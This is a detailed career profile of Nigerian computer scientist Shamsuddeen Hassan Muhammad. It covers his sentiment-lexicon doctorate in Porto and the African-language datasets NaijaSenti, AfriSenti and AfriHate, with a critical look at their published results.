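# Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad: career and work from Bayero University Kano to Imperial College London

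## Education and teaching in Kano, Manchester and Porto, to 2023

Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad is a Nigerian computer scientist who builds datasets and tests for language software in African languages, above all Hausa, which is spoken mainly in northern Nigeria and Niger. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with making software handle human language. Current systems learn to translate, answer questions or sort texts from large numbers of examples, but few digital examples exist for most African languages. *Enhancing Sentiment Analysis for Hausa Language with Improved Hausa Text Stemmer (HTS)* (Mahadi and Borodo, 2025) puts the number of Hausa speakers at over 86 million but still classes the language as low-resource. A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data for training software.

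Annotators, usually native speakers, produce labelled data by reading texts one at a time and attaching the correct answer to each. In sentiment analysis, the subject of Muhammad's doctorate, the answer is whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Software for this task needs either labelled examples or a list of words with scores, and people have to make these for each language and often for each subject area.

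### Degrees and lecturing in Kano and Manchester

Muhammad received a BSc in computer science from Bayero University, Kano, in 2009. According to his CV, he won the award for second-best graduating student in the subject. He lectured in computer science at Saadatu Rimi College of Education, also in Kano State, from 2010 until 2012, when he moved to the computer science department at Bayero, where he still holds a post.

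Between 2012 and 2017 he taught linear algebra, discrete mathematics, data structures and algorithms, Python programming and data mining to undergraduates there, and research methods and cloud computing to postgraduates. He also lists, without dates, serving on the university senate and its examination committee and coordinating a joint degree in computer science with economics. The only publication on his CV from these years is a 2016 article with A. Mustapha and K. Haruna on the uptake of massive open online courses in sub-Saharan Africa.

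Muhammad received his master's degree from the University of Manchester in 2013. Barry Cheetham supervised his dissertation on error-correcting codes in wireless communication. These codes add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can detect and repair errors caused by noise. The dissertation did not involve language, and Muhammad's list of publications includes nothing on NLP, his later field, from before he went to Porto.

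The Manchester degree and the Bayero post overlap. His CV lists him at Bayero continuously from 2012 and gives only the year he finished his master's. A British master's normally takes about a year, so he probably left for Manchester soon after Bayero appointed him, or joined Bayero while still a student. It is unclear whether he had study leave.

Public money paid for much of his education. His CV lists two scholarships for the master's, a postgraduate scholarship from the Kano State government and a $25,000 scholarship from NITDA, Nigeria's information technology agency. It lists two more for the doctorate, one from TETFund, the Nigerian public fund for higher education, and a €52,000 scholarship from the Faculty of Science at Porto. He turned down a doctoral scholarship from Jiangsu University in China. The dates of the awards are unclear, because the CV puts both master's scholarships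 under 2018, five years after the degree, along with a travel grant for a conference held in 2022.

### The doctorate

Muhammad did his doctorate in Portugal, on the MAPi programme in computer science, which the universities of Minho, Aveiro and Porto run jointly. He was also at LIAAD, the artificial intelligence and decision support laboratory of the Porto research institute INESC TEC, according to a profile published while he was still a student by HausaNLP, the Hausa research group he co-founded. According to his CV, he held the INESC TEC post from 2020 to 2023 and received his PhD from the University of Porto in 2023. His thesis was titled "Domain-Specific and Context-Aware Approaches to Sentiment Analysis".

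Muhammad's CV lists one supervisor, Pavel Brazdil, but his website lists two, Brazdil and Alípio Jorge. The published work is consistent with the website. Both men co-authored his first paper on the thesis topic, and in a 2022 journal article from the project, Brazdil is credited with supervision and Jorge is thanked for his support.

The starting date has to be inferred, but 2018 or 2019 would fit the evidence. The INESC TEC post begins in 2020, but Muhammad also holds a certificate in higher-education teaching from the University of Porto dated 2019, his regular courses at Bayero stop in 2017, and his first paper with Brazdil and Jorge came out in spring 2020. He remained on the Bayero faculty throughout, according to a profile at the Arewa Data Science Academy, a free training scheme he founded. Outside both universities, he qualified in 2020 as an instructor with The Carpentries, which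 trains researchers in coding and data skills, and from 2021 he was a lead teaching assistant for about 100 students on Neuromatch Academy's deep learning course.

### Building a lexicon for one domain

The two halves of the thesis title correspond to two weaknesses of sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words scored by how positive or negative they are. A program looks up the words of a text in the lexicon and combines their scores. The method's main attraction is that users can see exactly why the program produced its result. But a word's sentiment depends on the subject. For example, "grown" is positive when it describes a share price but negative when it describes a tumour. A list of single words also can't account for context, so "good" gets the same score in "very good" and "not good".

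*Incremental Approach for Automatic Generation of Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicon* (Muhammad, Brazdil and Jorge, 2020) addressed the first weakness. Writing a new lexicon by hand for every domain is slow, and no single collection of texts contains all the words that matter in a domain. The paper proposed generating the lexicon automatically from texts that people had already rated, then updating it as more texts arrived from the same domain or a new one. For each word, the program collects the ratings of the texts that contain it and infers a score from their distribution. Words with a nonzero score enter the lexicon. An earlier method by other researchers sorted ratings into negative, neutral and positive before counting them, so a mildly negative text counted as much as a strongly negative one. Using the whole distribution preserves that difference. The five-page paper, published in the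 proceedings of the 2020 European Conference on Information Retrieval, was more a proposal than a full test.

*Semi-Automatic Approaches for Exploiting Shifter Patterns in Domain-Specific Sentiment Analysis* (Brazdil, Muhammad, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022) reported the full test two years later, on European Portuguese newspaper articles about economics and finance. The test began with 23 articles containing 398 sentences. Two linguists on the team rated each sentence from −3 to 3, and two others settled disagreements. Because a rating for a long sentence gives little information about any one word in it, the team cut the sentences into 1,754 shorter pieces, some of them single words, and rated each piece separately.

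The score of a word is then a weighted average of the ratings of the pieces that contain it:

score = Σ (rating × weight) ÷ (0.5 + Σ weight)

The weight of a piece is 1 divided by the number of sentiment-bearing words in it, so a short piece counts for more than a long one. The constant 0.5 pulls the scores of rare words towards zero and barely changes those of common ones. The article uses the word *impostos* (taxes) as an example. If it occurs in two pieces, "low taxes", rated 1, and "taxes" alone, rated −1, a plain average would be 0. With the weights, "low taxes" counts for 0.5 and "taxes" for 1, and the score is (0.5 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 1.5) = −0.25. This is mildly negative, in line with the linguists' negative rating of the word on its own.

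One run of this procedure produced a lexicon of 1,246 words, which the team called Ecolex. Some of its scores differ from those in a general Portuguese lexicon, such as "responsibility", which scores 0.851 in Ecolex and −1 in the general lexicon. Because Ecolex is small, the team also merged it with the general lexicon, which has about 5,500 entries, and kept the Ecolex score for words in both.

### Shifters

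The team addressed the second weakness with shifters, words that change the sentiment of nearby words. An intensifier such as "very" multiplies the score of its target by a number above 1, for example 2. An attenuator such as "slightly" multiplies it by a number below 1, for example 0.5. A reverser such as "not" multiplies a positive score by about −0.8 but a negative one by about −0.2, because "not good" is clearly negative while "not bad" is only faintly positive.

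As an illustration, take "good" at 0.9, close to its real value in Ecolex, and an invented score of −0.9 for "bad":

| Phrase | Effect of the shifter | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | strengthens | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| slightly good | weakens | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| not good | reverses a positive word | −0.8 × 0.9 | −0.72 |
| not bad | reverses a negative word | −0.2 × −0.9 | 0.18 |

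The working system also adds a tenth of a reversing word's own lexicon score. In "does not generate adequate fiscal income", the scores of "generate" (0.333) and "adequate" (0.4) add up to 0.733. Multiplying by −0.8 gives −0.586, and adding a tenth of the score of "not" (−0.401) brings the total to −0.627.

Finding which words a shifter acts on is harder. In an earlier version, the team used distance and had to fix in advance how many words apart a shifter and its target could be. In 2022 they replaced this with a dependency parser, a program that turns a sentence into a tree showing which word grammatically depends on which. The shifter's place in the tree determines its scope, so in the fiscal income example "not" applies to the whole phrase and not just the verb. When a sentence contains several shifters, the system works from the bottom of the tree upwards. In "does not work badly", "badly"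 reverses "work", then "not" reverses the result, giving 0.001, just above neutral.

The team wrote these rules by hand. Each pattern specifies the target's grammatical class, its polarity (positive or negative), and a list of eligible shifters. Polarity matters because some shifters go with only one kind of target. One can squander money or an opportunity, for example, but hardly a crisis. When the team found a new shifter, such as "cancel" in "cancelled the growth", they checked whether it also worked with negative words ("cancel the crisis"), added related forms such as "cancellation", and searched dictionaries for synonyms. This was slow, and they hoped to automate it later. They also noted that Portuguese is relatively low-resource compared with English, so fewer ready-made tools were available.

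### The comparison with a neural network

By 2022 most researchers had moved from lexicons to neural networks, which learn from examples without hand-written rules but do not directly show the reasons for their decisions. The Porto team wanted to know how much accuracy they would lose by using the readable method, so they compared it with mBERT, a language model pre-trained on Wikipedia in 100 languages, which they trained further on the same rated texts. They repeated the comparison on six splits of the data and scored both systems with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for positive and negative texts, weighted by how common each class is.

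| Test material | Lexicon with shifters | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Short pieces | 69.5 | 75.9 |
| Whole sentences | 66.4 | 66.8 |

The network scored 6.4 points higher than the readable method on short pieces (the article's text gives 5.4 in one place). The two scored almost the same on whole sentences, and Brazdil and colleagues concluded that the readable method performs virtually as well. They attributed this mainly to the shifters, which had raised the merged lexicon's score on sentences from 62.4 to 66.4.

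Both conclusions look less certain in the detailed results. The general Portuguese lexicon, without shifters or Ecolex, scored 66.2 on whole sentences, practically the same as the best system. Adding shifters to it lowered the score to 59.9. The shifters helped some lexicons and hurt another, so it is hard to say how much they contributed overall.

The tie with mBERT has a different problem. In four of the five training runs, mBERT's published scores for the fourth and sixth splits are identical to the decimal, although about two thirds of the test sentences are negative in the fourth and only about a third in the sixth. This looks like a copying error. It affects the result because mBERT did worst on these two splits, averaging about 48 against 73 to 80 on the others. Without them, mBERT averages about 76 on whole sentences, while the lexicon system stays at about 66. Each split also had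 only about 66 test sentences. The claim that the readable method performs almost as well as mBERT is therefore not well established, though a user who needs explanations might still accept the gap.

The error analysis is probably the more durable part of the article. Some of the lexicon system's mistakes came from missing words. It scored "more disadvantaged" as zero because "disadvantaged" was not on the list, and doubling the score for "more" still gave zero. Other mistakes occurred because the parser reduced verbs to the wrong base form. Still others came from inconsistent human ratings. "The aim is to reduce the debt" is positive to a reader who thinks of the goal and negative to one who thinks of the debt, and no rule can match labels that switch between the two readings. The same inconsistency affected the network, which also got simple words such as "profitable" wrong.

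Later in 2022, Muhammad, Brazdil and Idris Abdulmumin presented the approach in a workshop paper, *Domain-Specific Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis using Contextual Shifter Patterns*. Muhammad's CV also lists two manuscripts on combining the two kinds of system, both under review at the time. None of these experiments used an African language, but he was working on African languages in parallel, in the tweet collections NaijaSenti and AfriSenti, where the first task was to obtain labelled examples.

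## Sentiment datasets, HausaNLP and Masakhane, 2020 to 2023

The Portuguese experiments used newspaper articles that linguists had rated, a ready-made parser and a general lexicon. Researchers had few such resources for Nigerian languages. In April 2021 the Lacuna Fund, which pays for openly available training data, agreed to fund HausaNLP researchers at Bayero, who planned a collection of texts, a sentiment lexicon and a hate speech lexicon for Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá (Lacuna Fund, *Announcing Our Second Round of Funding for Datasets for Low Resource Languages*, 2021). Their partners were a sentiment analysis laboratory at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia, LIAAD in Porto, and Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers who build language technology for African languages.

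The project was also part of Muhammad's doctorate, according to INESC TEC. His CV lists him as principal investigator and gives the grant as $60,000, with a further $8,500 from the same fund for a shared task, a public competition on a common dataset. The fund's announcement does not include names or amounts. Lexicons were central to the plan, as they were to his thesis, but the labelled tweets mattered more in the end because the team used them to train and test neural networks.

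### HausaNLP, Masakhane and the Arewa academy

HausaNLP is an open research group that produces datasets and software for Hausa. Its website lists 14 researchers, nine of them lecturers at Bayero. Muhammad calls himself its founder on his CV but its co-founder on his website. "Co-founder" is probably right, because his Bayero colleague Ibrahim Said Ahmad also claims that role in his profile on the Arewa academy's site, *Ibrahim S. Ahmad*. The founding date is unclear. Muhammad's CV lists the group under 2022, but the group already had the Lacuna grant in 2021.

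Besides the sentiment data, members built Hausa Visual Genome, a set of 32,923 images with descriptions in English and Hausa. They machine-translated the English descriptions, then corrected the Hausa against the images. For a related dataset, HaVQA, they manually translated 6,022 questions and answers about images. The group also publishes HERDPhobia, a dataset of hate speech against Fulani herdsmen. Because many Hausa resources remained scattered and hard to find, *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) introduced an online catalogue of datasets, tools and papers.

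Muhammad was a member of Masakhane and co-authored large joint papers there. One of them, MasakhaNER (2021), introduced a dataset for training software to find the names of people, places and organisations in African-language text. The paper has 61 authors, so his share of the work is hard to judge. He also co-authored its 2022 successor and a study of news translation. He lists himself as a co-organiser of AfricaNLP, the yearly workshop on NLP for African languages, in 2021 and 2023.

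The Arewa Data Science Academy, Muhammad's free training scheme, mainly serves students in northern Nigeria (*arewa* is Hausa for "north"). Ahmad also claims to have co-founded it. In *Arewa Data Science Fellowship*, Muhammad (2023) invited applications for a 16-week course with a monthly stipend and wrote that he wanted to inspire the next generation of researchers in the North. The academy lists Google Research, TensorFlow, HausaNLP and Bayero as sponsors.

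The academy admitted 81 people to its second cohort in October 2023 (Aliyu, 2023, *Arewa Data Science Academy Announces Successful Applicants*). About 45% already knew some Python. Only 14 were women, although the academy particularly aims to reach women. Another 19 people, many of them from the first cohort, started a course in deep learning.

### NaijaSenti

Twitter let researchers filter tweets by language, but Amharic was the only African language among the 70 it supported. For *NaijaSenti*, Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for tweets in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin using stopwords, very common words like "the" and "of" in English. They combined these with happy and sad emojis to find tweets that expressed a feeling. They also machine-translated an English sentiment lexicon into every language except Pidgin and used it as a filter. They took neutral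 tweets from news accounts.

These shortcuts caused errors. Neighbouring languages share stopwords, so a search for the Igbo word "nke" also returned Hausa tweets. To reduce these errors, the team searched within 25 miles of places where people mainly speak the target language, then ran language-identification software on the results. No such software existed for Pidgin, so they built their own from a list of Pidgin stopwords. News accounts could also dominate the sample. Conversations involving BBC Hausa made up 54% of the tweets from Hausa accounts. Limiting the number of tweets per conversation reduces this problem.

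Three native speakers then labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on three rounds of 100 tweets and agreed poorly in the first two, so the team switched to a simpler set of instructions. After that they worked in batches of 1,000. The team settled disagreements as follows:

| Labels from the three annotators | Result |
|---|---|
| All the same | The label stands |
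| All different | The team discards the tweet |
| Two positive, one neutral | Positive |
| Two positive, one negative | An independent annotator decides |

The same rules applied with positive and negative swapped. The last rule departs from an ordinary majority vote. The team reasoned that two careful people can read the same opinion in opposite ways, so a 2–1 split between positive and negative needs another look.

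Missing accents made many tweets ambiguous. Yorùbá uses tone to distinguish words, but Twitter users often leave out the accents that mark it. Without them, "Awon omo fo abo" can mean that the children washed the dishes or broke them. About 43% of the Igbo tweets also contained English, which added to the difficulty.

Annotators rarely agreed on which tweets were mixed, so the team kept only the positive, negative and neutral labels in the final dataset. The table gives the dataset's size, two measures of label quality, and the score of AfriBERTa, a neural network trained only on African languages. Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the "new annotators" column, three other people relabelled a sample of 200 tweets, and the team compared their majority label with the official one.

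| Language | Tweets | Kappa | New annotators, F1 | AfriBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 27,260 | 0.61 | 75 | 81.0 |
| Igbo | 23,288 | 0.52 | 76 | 81.2 |
| Yorùbá | 27,396 | 0.60 | 85 | 80.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17,243 | 0.46 | 78 | 70.9 |

The kappa values somewhat overstate agreement, because when two annotators agreed on one of the three remaining labels and the third had chosen "mixed" or "indeterminate", the team changed the third label to match. With all five labels, kappa for Hausa was 0.49. Agreement fell over the 30 batches, although the team had expected it to improve with practice, and they advised other projects to keep checking quality throughout.

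AfriBERTa scored higher than the new annotators on Hausa and Igbo. The comparison is rough because the two columns use different F1 averages and the human sample is small. But it suggests that software had little room to improve on these two languages, since people disagreed about many of the answers.

AfriBERTa averaged 78.3 across the four languages. The weakest of the five networks averaged 76.9, so the choice of network made only a small difference. AfriBERTa's practical advantage was its small size. It has 126 million parameters, against 559 million for the largest network tested, so laboratories without expensive hardware can run it.

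Labelled data made a much larger difference. After training only on English tweets, AfriBERTa averaged 49.9 on the Nigerian languages. In a separate test on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, training on 100 labelled tweets in the target language worked better than training on English, and 1,000 raised the score to about 70. A few annotators can label 1,000 tweets fairly quickly, so this approach is practical for languages with little funding.

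### AfriSenti

*AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection to 14 languages. It added Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya from Ethiopia, Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi, Xitsonga and Mozambican Portuguese. The four Nigerian languages account for more than half of the dataset's 112,515 tweets. Hausa has 22,155 tweets, while Xitsonga has 1,264.

The team again searched by place and vocabulary, with adjustments for each language. A search for Lagos returned tweets in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa, Pidgin and English, so place names alone were not enough. Few African languages had stopword lists, so the team made some by counting words in news and religious texts and deleting those tied to one subject, such as "God". For Algerian Arabic, native speakers suggested search words, including the names of cities. For Twi and Xitsonga, annotators marked the language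 of 2,000 tweets by hand, and the team trained a model on these to identify the language of the rest. The team finished collecting tweets before Twitter changed its access policy in 2023.

In most languages, three native speakers labelled each tweet. This time the team took a simple majority vote and discarded tweets on which all three disagreed. In Algerian Arabic, where sarcasm caused many disputes, two more annotators reviewed the difficult cases. For the Ethiopian languages, two people labelled each tweet and a third, more experienced person chose the final label. The team also published the individual labels, because a majority vote can hide consistent differences between annotators from different backgrounds.

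Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.41 for Algerian Arabic to 0.66 for Hausa, except for Oromo, where it was 0.20. These scores use a different version of kappa from the one in NaijaSenti. The team struggled to find annotators for Oromo and Tigrinya, and unreliable internet access and a shortage of computers slowed the work. They trained the Oromo annotators but still found severe problems in the labels.

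For a baseline, the team tested seven neural networks on the 12 languages that had training data. AfroXLMR-large, a multilingual network adapted to African languages, had the highest average, 67.2, with scores ranging from 80.7 on Hausa to 47.3 on Xitsonga. Among the smaller networks, XLM-T did best with 64.7, although its developers had adapted it to tweets rather than to African languages. Adapting a network to tweets therefore seems to help, as does adapting it to the language.

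The team barred commercial users and state actors from using the data without permission, because governments could use sentiment analysis to find and suppress dissent.

### The SemEval-2023 shared task

AfriSenti became the dataset for a competition at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks. It was the first SemEval task devoted to African languages. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 12*, counted 213 registered participants, of whom 44 teams submitted results. The competition had three subtasks:

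| Subtask | Labelled data for training | Submissions | Baseline F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual, 12 languages | Same language as the test | 44 | 67.20 | 71.31 |
| Multilingual, 12 languages | All 12 languages | 32 | 71.20 | 75.06 |
| Zero-shot, Oromo and Tigrinya | Other languages only | 34 | 57.90 | 58.15 |

The organisers' results table has 33 multilingual entries, one more than the number in their abstract.

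The team NLNDE won the first two subtasks. It trained AfroXLMR-large, the baseline network, further to predict missing words, first in general text in the target language and then in the competition's tweets, before training it on the sentiment labels. For the multilingual subtask, NLNDE also chose which languages to combine for each target, since training on an unsuitable language can make the model worse. For Hausa, one of its methods selected Kinyarwanda, Twi, Algerian Arabic and Pidgin.

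The multilingual scores in the table are about four points higher than the monolingual ones, largely because they are averaged differently. In the monolingual subtask, every language counts equally. In the multilingual one, the organisers pooled all the tweets, so languages with large test sets, such as Hausa, count for more, and these tend to have high scores. Weighting NLNDE's monolingual scores by the size of each test set gives about 74.8, almost the same as its multilingual 75.06. For the baseline, the same calculation removes the gap entirely. Multilingual training did make it possible to use one model for many languages, but there is little evidence here that it improved accuracy.

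Zero-shot means that a system gets no labelled examples in the test language and has to learn from other languages how to recognise positive and negative tweets. This is harder, as the drop from 78.3 to 49.9 on a fixed set of languages in NaijaSenti had already shown. Poor Oromo labels probably also explain part of the low average in the competition, just as inconsistent ratings had caused some of the errors in the Portuguese experiments. The winning team, UCAS-IIE-NLP, scored 70.47 on Tigrinya, close to the best monolingual average, but only 45.82 on Oromo.

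UCAS-IIE-NLP used sentiment lexicons to help its network, which the organisers took as a sign that lexicons are still useful. This is weak evidence, because the team beat the baseline by only 0.25 points overall and fell below it on Oromo.

The organisers had offered a prize category for teams with at least one African member. But none of the top teams in the three subtasks had an African affiliation, so the organisers called for more collaboration. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023) describes the entry by members of HausaNLP, who tried three existing networks and scored 66.31 in the monolingual subtask, slightly below the baseline.

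All these scores come from the models of 2022 and 2023 and don't indicate what current models can do. Later work built on the finding that language and style both matter. In *Four Papers Accepted at AfricaNLP 2025* (2025), Muhammad announced AfroXLMR-Social, a model that he and his co-authors adapted to African social media. For Hausa, the 2025 review by Muhammad and colleagues still gives 0.81, the NaijaSenti score from 2022. The review also includes a later study with 92% accuracy, but that study used film reviews, so the two figures aren't comparable.

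### Collaborators

Many of Muhammad's current collaborators began working together on these datasets. Idris Abdulmumin, of Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria, was second author of both AfriSenti papers. His background was in machine translation, the subject of the doctorate he finished at Bayero in 2023, according to Arewa Data Science Academy's *Idris Abdulmumin*. He later managed the grant for the hate speech dataset AfriHate. Ahmad worked on NaijaSenti and AfriSenti and helped organise the competition.

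David Adelani, then at Saarland University and later at University College London, was first author of MasakhaNER and helped develop AfroXLMR. Seid Muhie Yimam, in Hamburg, contributed an earlier set of labelled Amharic tweets and had helped develop WebAnno, the software used to annotate the Ethiopian-language data. Abinew Ali Ayele, of Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia, probably worked on the Ethiopian languages too.

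Saif Mohammad, of Canada's National Research Council, wrote the simpler labelling instructions and had organised earlier SemEval tasks on emotion and opinion. Sebastian Ruder, at Google Research, had published on adapting pre-trained networks to new kinds of text, one of the main techniques in NaijaSenti. Nedjma Ousidhoum, at Cambridge and then Cardiff, co-wrote the AfriSenti papers and co-organised the competition. Her specific contribution is unclear because the papers do not break down the work by author.

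### Other grants and honours

Muhammad lists several other grants from these years. He was principal investigator on a $40,000 grant in 2022 for an African research network on AI in education, and on a ₦5 million Nigerian grant in 2023 for detecting offensive language. He was also co-investigator on a $120,000 Lacuna grant for recordings of Nigerian speech. Oracle awarded him $50,000 for cloud computing, and Google gave $18,000 through its exploreCSR programme. He lists a smaller Google award as $7,000 on his CV and $10,000 on his website.

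In 2023, the AfricaNLP workshop in Kigali gave Muhammad a best paper award. The *Awards & Recognitions* page on his website lists it as Best Non-archival Paper, for AfriSenti, though his CV does not name the paper. The workshop did not formally publish non-archival papers, so the team was free to publish AfriSenti elsewhere. Muhammad and his colleagues published it that December in Singapore at EMNLP, a major NLP conference.

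On the same page, Muhammad lists a 2020 Wikimedia research award for a paper on machine translation by a large group of Masakhane members. He also lists a 2023 Area Chair Award from the IJCNLP-AACL conference for MasakhaNER. He probably meant MasakhaNEWS, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic. That was the paper he co-authored at the 2023 conference, while MasakhaNER had appeared in a journal two years earlier.

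## Imperial College London and present posts, 2024 to 2026

After his doctorate, Muhammad joined the Department of Computing at Imperial College London as a Google DeepMind Academic Fellow. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, funds these university posts, partly to support researchers from backgrounds under-represented in AI. Idle announced a three-year term in *Computing welcomes Dr. Shamsuddeen Muhammad as Google DeepMind Academic Fellow*. The fellow can research any topic in AI and related fields. The fellow spends at least 70% of the time on research and the rest on supervising master's and doctoral students, training in technology innovation, and outreach to students from under-represented groups.

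Muhammad used this freedom to continue working on African languages. He wrote in a short note on his website, *Joining Imperial College London as a Google DeepMind Academic Fellow*, that he also expected to work with DeepMind researchers, but his main papers from the period mostly continue older collaborations. AfriHate, his largest project of these years, has 27 authors, none of whom gives DeepMind as an affiliation, although the paper acknowledges DeepMind's support.

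Imperial later advertised another DeepMind fellowship, on using AI against drug-resistant infections. In Cooper's notice, *Fleming Initiative and Google DeepMind launch fellowship on AI for AMR*, the head of department, Alessandra Russo, called Muhammad the department's first DeepMind fellow.

Muhammad announced his move to Imperial on 18 January 2024, according to the *News* page of his website, but his CV lists both the fellowship and the post under 2023. He probably won the fellowship in 2023 and arrived in January 2024.

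### AfriHate: the grant and the tweets

AfriHate is a collection of tweets for training and testing software that detects hate speech. It began before the fellowship, with a Lacuna Fund grant of $147,000 on which Muhammad lists himself as principal investigator. The published paper acknowledges the fund but doesn't give the amount. *AfriHate* (2022), a listing by IRCAI, an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, describes an early plan for 14 languages from six countries. The partners were Bayero, Bahir Dar University, LIAAD and the University of Hamburg.

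The dataset had 90,437 tweets in 15 languages when Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) published it in *AFRIHATE* at NAACL, a major NLP conference. Twelve of the languages were already in AfriSenti, and Somali, isiXhosa and isiZulu were new. Swahili has 21,092 tweets and Hausa 6,644. The smallest set has 1,250 tweets and is either Algerian or Moroccan Arabic. It is unclear which, because the figures for the two are swapped between two of the paper's tables.

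The team wanted to address two failures of moderation in Africa. Platforms often leave hate speech in African languages unmoderated, and when they do act, they may remove harmless posts because of a single keyword. The Hausa word *aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

Keywords were still the main way to find tweets. Native speakers suggested hateful, abusive or controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. For Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin, the team also relabelled tweets from older datasets, including the negative Swahili tweets in AfriSenti.

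Most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot for AfriHate were harmless, so annotators for Hausa and several other languages first searched a separate pool for tweets that looked hateful or abusive. This makes the data more useful for training, but the proportions in AfriHate therefore don't show how common hate speech is on Twitter. Hateful tweets make up 58% of the Tigrinya set and 5% of the Hausa set, partly because of how the team collected them.

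### Separating hate from abuse

Annotators chose between three labels:

| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hate | Hatred towards a group or individual because of race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or another characteristic, including threats of violence |
| Abusive | Rude, insulting or belittling language meant to offend or harm an individual |
| Neutral | No bad language of either kind |

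Under these definitions, calling someone an idiot is abusive, while calling all members of an ethnic group animals is hateful. Annotators also marked the target of each hateful tweet: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. Politics was the most common target in Tigrinya, and ethnicity was the most common in Swahili. The Hausa target data seem incomplete, because the paper reports 343 hateful Hausa tweets but only 72 targets, and every hateful tweet should have at least one.

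Commercial crowdsourcing sites have few workers who speak African languages, so the team recruited and trained three to 11 native speakers for each language and appointed another to check quality. Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the team used the majority label.

Four labels can split evenly, and the AfriHate paper doesn't explain how such ties were resolved. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which reused the individual labels to study differences between annotators, gives "hate" priority in ties in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá. It is unclear whether the original team used the same rule. If they did, it may have increased the share of hate in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, which have the highest shares in the dataset.

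Muhammad and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that assumes annotators who guess would choose each label equally often:

kappa = (P − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

P is the proportion of cases in which two annotators agree, and k is the number of labels. Scores ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. Hausa scored 0.75, which means that with three labels, pairs of annotators agreed about 83% of the time. This version of the score overstates agreement when one label is much more common than the others. Nearly 60% of the Hausa tweets are neutral, so two people would often agree on "neutral" by chance. Adjusting for this would reduce the Hausa score to roughly 0.68, which is still fairly good for a subjective task.

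Muhammad also co-authored HausaHate (2024), a smaller dataset of 2,000 Facebook comments. According to his author page in the ACL Anthology, the three annotators were native speakers and NLP experts. They first separated offensive comments from inoffensive ones, then marked whether the offensive ones targeted race, gender or neither.

### How well models detected hate

The AfriHate team compared three approaches. First, they trained several fairly small networks on the labelled tweets. The best of these was AfroXLMR-76L, whose earlier training had covered all 15 languages. Second, they prompted large language models (LLMs) with the definitions and up to 20 labelled examples, without any further training. These models were GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and nine open models. Third, they tested SetFit, a method for training a small network on only a few labelled examples. Even with 20 examples,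 SetFit did much worse on average than AfroXLMR-76L or GPT-4o.

One AfroXLMR-76L network trained on all 15 languages together has an average F1 score of about 74, compared with 73 for separate networks and 68 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. These averages weight the three classes equally, then the languages, and come from a single run and a single prompt. The paper's headline scores are higher, at 78.16 for the joint network and 70.79 for GPT-4o, but they leave out Swahili. They also appear to give more weight to the larger classes, which hides poor performance on hate in languages where hateful tweets are rare.

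The scores for the hate class alone differ much more between languages:

| Language | Hateful tweets | Separate network | Joint network | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 343 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| isiZulu | 147 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Somali | 388 | 30.8 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 53.0 |

The trained networks were far better than GPT-4o at identifying hateful tweets in Hausa and far worse in Yorùbá. Muhammad and colleagues suggested that prompting an LLM may work better where there are few hateful tweets to train on. Yorùbá had at most 50 outside the test set, because the team reserved at least 100 tweets of each class for testing. But isiZulu had slightly fewer, and the networks did well there, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

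Joint training improved the overall score in 11 of the 15 languages but lowered it in Hausa. GPT-4o had the best overall score in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yorùbá. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the comparison doesn't show whether trained networks would still score higher.

The team asked people not to use models built on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, because false positives are likely. They wanted any deployed system to involve a native or near-native speaker.

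### BRIGHTER and the emotion task

Muhammad also led a project on emotions, which are harder to label than sentiment because one text can express several at once. *BRIGHTER* (2025) presents texts in 28 languages, mostly low-resource ones from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. Fluent speakers labelled the texts for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and a text can have any number of these labels or none. They also rated how intense the emotions were. Model performance varied widely between languages and kinds of text.

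The dataset was the basis of SemEval-2025 Task 11, a shared task that Muhammad co-organised. *PromotionGo at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), one team's entry, explains that the labels represent what the speaker most likely felt, judging from the text, rather than what readers feel themselves. The team had 65,098 training examples in 28 languages. The full task covered 32 languages, 17 of them African, according to *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025). The other four languages probably came from a related dataset by Tadesse Belay and colleagues.

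### POLAR

POLAR is about polarization, or hostile division between groups. Muhammad had a smaller role here. Usman Naseem of Macquarie University in Australia and Seid Muhie Yimam led the work, and Muhammad is second to last of 43 authors.

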